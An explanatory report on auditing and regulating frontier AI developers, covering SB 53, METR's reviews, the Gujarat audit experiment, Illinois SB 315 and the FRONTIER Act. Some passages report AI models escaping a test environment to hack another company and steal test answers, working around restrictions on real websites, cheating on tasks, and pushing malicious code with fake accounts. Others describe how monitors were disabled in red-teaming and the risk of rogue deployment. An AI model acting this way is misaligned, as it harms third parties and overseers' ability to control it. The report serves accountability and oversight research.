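Self-assessment was the most common requirement, appearing in 90 provisions, while 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party and some offered both. Governments had often borrowed the independent checks from financial supervision or data protection. Most provisions named a type of test but did not define a failing result, so a company could satisfy many of them by testing its own model against its own standard.

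The researchers counted provisions without weighting them by importance, so a government that publishes long guidance scores higher than one that passes a short law. Thirteen of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions, for instance, come from the state of New South Wales. The study also leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. But the lack of enforcement does not depend on the counting method. Eleven jurisdictions had a body for evaluating AI, and only the EU's could act on its findings.

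### Did OpenAI follow its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex?

The first public test of SB 53 depended on the wording of a company's own rule. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards.

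The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had left out a required safeguard against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research when staff use it inside the company. The Midas Project argued that a High rating for cybersecurity is enough to trigger this safeguard, but OpenAI replied that the model must also have *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

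OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains support for both sides. It calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says OpenAI always meant the safeguard to apply only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI also concedes that its monitoring of internal use would not have met the framework's standard, because it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards and could not prevent harm. So if the safeguard was compulsory, OpenAI had largely admitted that it fell short.

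OpenAI's reading also depends on measuring long-range autonomy, but it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgment. In the same card, OpenAI reports that US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. This does not prove long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had set no firm threshold, but it makes a confident denial harder to accept.

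The framework's wording supports the critics' reading more than OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording could suggest the safeguard was required regardless of autonomy. It published its clarification on the day it released the model, although SB 53 would have allowed it to amend the framework beforehand. OpenAI may still have meant what it says it meant, and a court might accept that it acted in good faith.

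No ruling or penalty has become public, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute revived in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project's founder asked where the missing safeguards were, now that a model had plainly shown long-range autonomy. Several experts thought the models had also reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this.

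In August OpenAI said that Astra, a different unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It confirmed the rating in September in *Path to Astra*. The framework evidently influenced expensive decisions, but OpenAI itself decided when a model had reached the top level and was rewriting the framework at the same time.

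### Grading the companies from outside

Outsiders can compare companies without waiting for a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results and a survey they sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

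Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening human survival. The report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. It also found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. It advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

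The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because more careful companies are more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the indicators, and reviewers had less evidence about companies that didn't answer. The index therefore encourages disclosure, but a company that does good work in private may get a lower grade than it deserves. Another may get a higher grade than it deserves, because reviewers cannot give a low mark for a failure that nobody has disclosed.

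The institute also has its own position. One of its indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November the institute condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. Its index had still ranked Anthropic first, so simple hostility is unlikely to explain the grades.

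### When a company reports its own failures

Evidence a company gives about itself is often most convincing when it reflects badly on the company. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In a July case that Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

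Like the confession by Wirecard's board, this admission is strong evidence of the failure it describes. Anthropic's judgment in the same disclosure that these actions had minimal impact is much weaker evidence, and deserves the same weight as any other self-assertion.

The October report followed other unflattering disclosures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had left its bioweapons filters off for 11 months of work with contractors, covering 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had run one evaluation 141,006 times with unintended internet access, and that in three incidents a model hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review its old tests.

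Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading its August report, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Admissions cannot confirm that assumption, because a company might disclose ten embarrassing incidents and hide a far worse eleventh, or never have detected it. A company might also confess because it expects the victim to go public. The confession would still be good evidence that the incident happened, but weaker evidence that the company is candid.

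An independent list of incidents would help to estimate how many are missing from a company's own report. Suppose the company reports 20 incidents and the owners of affected websites separately report 10, of which 5 are also on the company's list. The company's list contains half of the incidents the website owners reported, so if it also contains about half of all incidents, the true total is around 40. This estimate is probably too low, because both lists tend to include the most conspicuous incidents and miss the least conspicuous.

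The law would not necessarily provide that second list. A false tip that ended up as spam is almost certainly not a critical safety incident under SB 53, so California would probably have had no right to a report of it.

### Employees who can go around the company

Staff may know about incidents that their employer has not disclosed. At Wirecard, Pav Gill, a lawyer in the Singapore office, passed documents to the Financial Times after an internal inquiry into suspicious accounts stalled. Because the documents bypassed management and the auditor, Wirecard could not choose which ones the newspaper saw.

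Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, and at least one recipient of these reports must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These protections are useful, but the reports stay inside the company unless Anthropic or the employee discloses them.

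SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, so they can report outside the company without its permission. From 2027 the Attorney General must also publish an annual summary of these reports, without names, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*.

This protection is most useful if many employees know the facts. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a serious omission, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The real figure could be much lower, since colleagues have the same loyalties and often own stock in the company. Anthropic's July revision reduced the minimum audience, which had previously included all staff with regular clearance. The company said some information was too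 sensitive to share so widely.

SB 53's whistleblower protection mainly covers employees who work on assessing or managing severe risks, so a contractor or an engineer in another department may not qualify. Employees may also fear for their careers despite the law. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

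### Punishing a broken promise

The best argument for these laws is that they can make a company's public promises easier to enforce. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI adopted an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released a programming model that scored 71.9% on the test. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model built for coding. Critics could only complain, but if a large developer did this in California today, the Attorney General could investigate and ask a court for a penalty.

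Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes SB 53's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That is a modest requirement, but the policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards, so it makes sense to let developers write their own and punish those who break them. A company that expects to be held to its word also has a reason to check that its promise is true before publishing it.

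The same threat gives companies a reason to promise less, just as they may disclose less in model cards to avoid being caught. A promise to take "appropriate measures" would have been much harder to break than xAI's rule. Gallagher therefore wants someone other than the developers to write minimum standards, as an independent board does for American company accounts. Compulsory outside audits alone would not solve this problem, because a company with a vague enough framework could pass an honest audit without making its models any safer.

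## METR's reviews: outside assessors working from company evidence

An outside assessor can judge an AI company only from what the company shares and what the assessor can find out alone. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is unusually open about which evidence came from which source. It generally explains in its reports what the company supplied, what METR had to leave out and whether the company could have stopped publication. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes significant free use of their models.

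One of METR's most detailed reviews concerns Claude Opus 4.6, the model that helped maintain its own tests. Anthropic had written a report arguing that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions it took on its own. The report considered eight ways this could happen, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself to computers outside the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses that argument claim by claim.

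### What METR had to work with

Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages it withheld from the public, and a draft critique by its internal reviewers. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged that publishing the five passages would have had a downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought part of one passage could have been published. Readers can't check this judgment, but they now have METR's view as well as Anthropic's on whether the redactions were reasonable.

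METR also had some evidence of its own, mostly from tests it had run for other purposes. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model, Opus 4.5, in five. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and cheating-detection methods for the two models. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Anthropic did not choose these tasks or report the results, so it could not select only the favourable results.

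### Agreeing for other reasons

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It agreed about five of the eight routes to catastrophe and mostly agreed about the other three. It also accepted that Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But it was unsure about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. METR expected that models could recognise artificial scenarios, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

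METR also objected to how Anthropic estimated the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them. It would have been fairer to question some of the 11 who had said no as well.

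METR based its overall agreement partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Outside evidence mattered more in METR's review of another Anthropic report, from February, on whether the company's models could automate research. METR (2026) found the evidence in that report inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

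METR agreed with Anthropic in both cases, but Anthropic could not cite weeks of uneventful public use when it decided to release the model.

### Answers that readers never saw

Anthropic's private answers led METR to soften or drop several objections. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the lack of information about this scan a significant problem. Anthropic then described the results, further scans and some checking by people, and METR downgraded the problem to minor. Through this exchange, readers of METR's review also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks.

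In another case, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained privately and METR withdrew its objection, but the explanation remains secret. METR also dropped an objection after Anthropic wrote that, on a particular test, the model generally does mention its cheating in its reasoning. METR apparently relied on Anthropic's statement, much as Wirecard's auditor relied on an executive's notes about unpaid debts, with the important difference that METR told its readers.

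In one answer to METR, Anthropic said that the experiment behind its finding about suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less good at completing such tasks unnoticed than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the report's other experiments.

This is sound reasoning. Suppose you think Anthropic's testing is equally likely to be careful, with faults in 5% of experiments, or hurried, with faults in 30%. The probability that any given experiment is faulty is then 17.5%. Learning that one experiment was faulty raises the probability that the testing was hurried from 50% to about 86%, and the probability that the next experiment is faulty from 17.5% to about 26%.

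Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then reviewed the revised version. The second review dropped two significant objections, six minor ones and one that a private answer had already settled. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the earlier one, which describes the report as METR first received it. The earlier review is better for judging how carefully Anthropic works on its own, because the revised report benefited from METR's corrections.

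### Who could stop publication

Anthropic could have vetoed the Opus 4.6 review, but METR only reworded one minor objection, to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if a veto had kept it from appearing.

METR said in March that it wanted companies to have no rights over future reviews except to make redactions. In October, however, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still worked under a veto for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced better access for METR, and they expect different terms in future.

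### Four companies in one report

METR had more freedom in a larger project published in May, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This time METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing the companies' arguments. It asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down.

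Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

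METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes both independent and company evidence. METR ran its own benchmarks and set the agents eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's systems. One of its researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

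The companies supplied other evidence, including private reports of incidents and statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Those statements don't cover accidents, such as the error Anthropic disclosed in Mythos Preview's training. An accident of this kind could affect one of METR's main findings, that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work.

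### What the companies could still withhold

METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave before approving the use of its private information, without METR announcing it. Readers therefore don't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

An industry can look safer than it is if companies can leave a review before it is published. Suppose ten companies join, four have a serious problem, and two of those four leave when the assessor finds it. The published report then covers eight companies, 25% of which have the problem, compared with 40% of the original ten. Publishing a list of participants at the start would solve this, but some companies might then refuse to join.

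Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. It removed several interesting supporting details without saying where.

METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it admits that this influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and made it slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Careful writers leave out weak claims, but METR had to decide which claims were weak while hoping that the same companies would take part again. It stands by its conclusions.

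*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence to include both freedom to publish and the ability to run tests, repeat them and keep doing so over time. Adan and colleagues studied twelve projects evaluating AI in Africa and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access were at most partly independent. METR has its own funding and can publish critical findings, but it can repeat the four-company exercise only if the companies give it access again.

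### A narrower successor

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but there was no sign of a second four-company report by early December. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest equivalent, though it covers only Anthropic. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company for it, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

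METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Doubling matters because it is part of Anthropic's own threshold for dangerous automation of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic said about this in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Someone who read only the public version could not have known that the company was so unsure.

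METR could report the estimate but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. This time METR had a contractual right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

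### Producing facts and judging them

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes two jobs that people often group together as auditing. *Fact generation* means producing new facts through one's own tests, and *evidence analysis* means judging facts the company supplies. Shlegeris classes the Opus 4.6 review as evidence analysis and the Frontier Risk Report as both. The jobs may need different people, because someone good at breaking into a company's computers is not necessarily good at weighing all its risks.

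Evidence analysis is good at catching bad arguments but poor at noticing when facts are missing. Suppose a reviewer always endorses a sound safety case and overlooks a serious problem 10% of the time when the company's documents show it. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a 50% probability of safety to about 91%. If the company has left the problem out of the documents, the reviewer might endorse the case 90% of the time. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the probability rises to only 53%.

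In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, as the institute described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Because the institute ran the test itself, the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to learn what the model had done.

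Shlegeris suspects that when the risks are greatest, third parties will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. The people analyzing the evidence would then be several steps away from whoever made the original observation.

### Public conclusions from private evidence

An assessor who has seen secrets can publish a conclusion without revealing them. Shlegeris provisionally calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an accusation. The term applies when the conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. Readers need only trust METR's honesty if it states that a scan failed on 4% of training tasks, but they must also trust its judgment if it states that a private explanation satisfied it.

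Anthropic defends the practice in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company argues that some safety information could help malicious users or competitors, so it shows that information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The alternative would often be to show the most sensitive facts to nobody outside the company.

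Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to rely on experts' opaque judgments about whether a company is safe, because the science of how AI might escape human control is still immature and has no settled ways to measure the danger. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

This objection is strong when the evidence is hard to interpret. An auditor can confirm a bank balance privately because other auditors would agree on what counts as confirmation. But much of the redacted evidence in METR's November assessment had several plausible interpretations. Another competent team might have read it differently, and outside researchers can't check because they can't see it. Giving the same private evidence to a second team that hadn't seen METR's conclusion would at least show how much the answer depends on who is judging.

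### Whether to mark down a company for silence

An assessor also has to decide what to conclude when a company refuses to share something. Shlegeris sees a problem with both obvious answers. If the assessor makes its best guess, a company that is doing worse than expected benefits from keeping quiet. If the assessor assumes the worst, its ratings are no longer honest estimates, and the company can dismiss them as uninformed.

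Suppose an assessor believes the average company deserves 50 out of 100 for security. Under the best-guess rule, a company that deserves 20 can get 50 by disclosing nothing. Under the harsh rule, a company that deserves 80 but has good reasons for secrecy might get zero, and its employees would know the rating was wrong. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies, had a similar problem when it initially gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind found the project less credible as a result.

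*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access "without adequate justification", as financial auditors already do. This works best when the auditor can see the material and the public can't. METR, for example, could judge whether the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report were reasonable because it had seen what was redacted. When a company withholds material from the auditor too, the auditor has to judge the company's reason without seeing the material. It could publish its best estimate with a separate grade for how much evidence it had, so that withholding evidence would lower the grade without distorting the estimate.

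### Four levels of assurance

Readers need some way to tell a light review from a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues, who include three members of METR's staff, propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on the company's word:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | What it could still miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
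|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the areas it samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That its monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring or hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
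| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Very little from the company | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-2, auditors use the company's documents to save time but base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. For example, they rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-4, the company's computers would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and several independent teams would make unannounced inspections. The paper compares this to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty.

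Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their dates for the two highest levels assume significant investment soon. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

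METR's Opus 4.6 review belongs at AAL-1. It took about three weeks, covered one kind of risk from one model, and relied largely on Anthropic's documents and written answers. METR saw the unredacted safety argument, which is more typical of AAL-2, but it did not spend months gathering direct evidence, and it accepted some of Anthropic's statements that it could have tested with more access.

The Frontier Risk Report falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR examined how whole companies used AI, tested their internal models itself and, at Anthropic, had a researcher attack the real monitoring system. But the assessment window was only a month for four companies, and METR relied on the companies' word about parts of their training. The November assessment came closer to AAL-2 because METR spent longer at one company and interviewed its staff, though the assessment covered only one question. Even a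 full AAL-2 audit would assume that the company was not actively deceiving the auditor, so it might not have detected the fraud at Wirecard.

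## Audits in Gujarat and Illinois: who chooses and pays the auditor

METR accepts no money from the AI companies it reviews. Most auditors are chosen and paid by the firm they audit, which can replace them the next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement can distort audits and tested an alternative.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how the system worked before their experiment. Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper: the regulator certified auditors, could strike off any who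 filed false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### What the experiment changed

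The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random 233 of them entered a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant themselves, so they were not competing for the same clients.
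4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from boilers, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

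Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. In the new system, the rate was about 80% lower, at roughly 5%.

A compliant reading therefore became much better evidence of compliance. In the old system, a reading that should have been over the limit had about a 65% chance of appearing compliant, compared with about 14% in the new system. Assuming auditors never invented violations, the likelihood ratio for a compliant reading rose from about 1.5 to about 7.

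In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and firms working in both reported more pollution at the plants they were randomly assigned to. So even if honest firms were more willing to join the new system, that does not explain the result.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for much of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

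The share of pollution readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

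### Which change mattered

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The changes also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some checks. An auditor assigned at random can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover it.

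Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised it.

The central fund was the least permanent part, because the researchers had raised its money for the study. According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted a statewide version in 2015, in which software assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. Plants therefore pay for their audits but cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. This seems a sensible compromise, though the experiment did not test it.

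### How far the result carries over to AI

AI auditors will have the same reason to please their clients. Duflo and colleagues believe all third-party audit markets share this conflict of interest, and nothing about AI seems likely to remove it. Gujarat's remedy may be harder to transfer to AI.

Two competent teams should get similar numbers when they measure emissions from the same chimney, but they may honestly disagree about whether a model could hide dangerous goals. A bonus for agreeing with a second team could then reward auditors for guessing the conventional answer. The bonus would work better for facts that a second team can reproduce, such as a test score or the share of training episodes with a particular error.

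Repeat checks also work better when each auditor has many clients. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, a team that falsified all 15 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of facing at least one. An AI auditor with a single client would have only a 20% chance. But there are few large AI developers, so a regulator could probably check every audit.

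Advance notice also matters. Plants in both systems knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls just for that day. Only the colleges visited unannounced. An AI developer that knew an audit was coming could similarly switch on monitoring that it normally leaves off.

Assigning a new auditor every year would be wasteful if it takes months to understand a company, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Gujarat also had unusual local support for reform. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* credits both the state's history of court-monitored pollution control and broad agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old audits were not working.

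### Illinois SB 315

In early July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to independent verification, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to report on themselves. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

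The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits, starting in January 2028, of developers that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which includes a requirement that the developer follow its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good.

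The table compares the Illinois rules with both of Gujarat's systems.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who sets the fee | The plant and the auditor | Researchers, at a flat rate | The developer and the auditor |
| Can pay depend on the findings? | Plants could arrange it | Only on their accuracy, in the second year | No |
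| Who certifies auditors | The regulator | The regulator | Nobody |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings | None required |
| Who receives the full report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer |

In some respects SB 315 is looser than the system that failed in Gujarat. It has no certification for auditors and no limit on how many years they can keep the same client. It fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but does not fine auditors who do poor work.

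The rules on money are stricter. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the result. But the auditor can still hope for repeat business. If an audit costs $1 million a year and a satisfied client stays for five years, an auditor that loses the client over a critical first report gives up $4 million in later fees. Random assignment removes the incentive to be lenient, because the client doesn't choose the next auditor.

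Publication should restrain developers somewhat. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which lists the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest. Outsiders would notice if a developer replaced its auditor after a damning report, but they might not if it did so before the auditor finished the report, which the audit rules do not forbid.

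The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. This protects valuable secrets but makes the audit harder to check. In Gujarat, a second team could go back and measure the same chimney. A second AI auditor would want to see what the first one examined, and a first auditor who couldn't take notes might have little to show. The accountants who reviewed Wirecard's audits treated undocumented work as not done.

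The developer can also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, but the state also receives only redacted copies, even when it requests one later. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue under the law, would presumably need other legal powers to see the missing passages. Gujarat's regulator received the whole report even under the old system.

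### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give the government more control over who can act as an auditor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

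The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit very similar to Illinois's for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation* to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois audit does not do.

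The developer would choose its verifier, but only from those licensed by the Department of Commerce. Before issuing a licence, an official there would have to find that the verifier was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

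The threat of revocation resembles Gujarat's bonus for accuracy, since a verifier would lose business if its findings proved wrong. The threat works only if someone finds the errors. The department could order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but the bill does not require such checks at random or at any fixed rate.

At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time. Officials could demand the unredacted version and review whether the developer had removed too much from the public one. These are clear improvements on Illinois, where the developer gets the report first and the state gets only the redacted copy.

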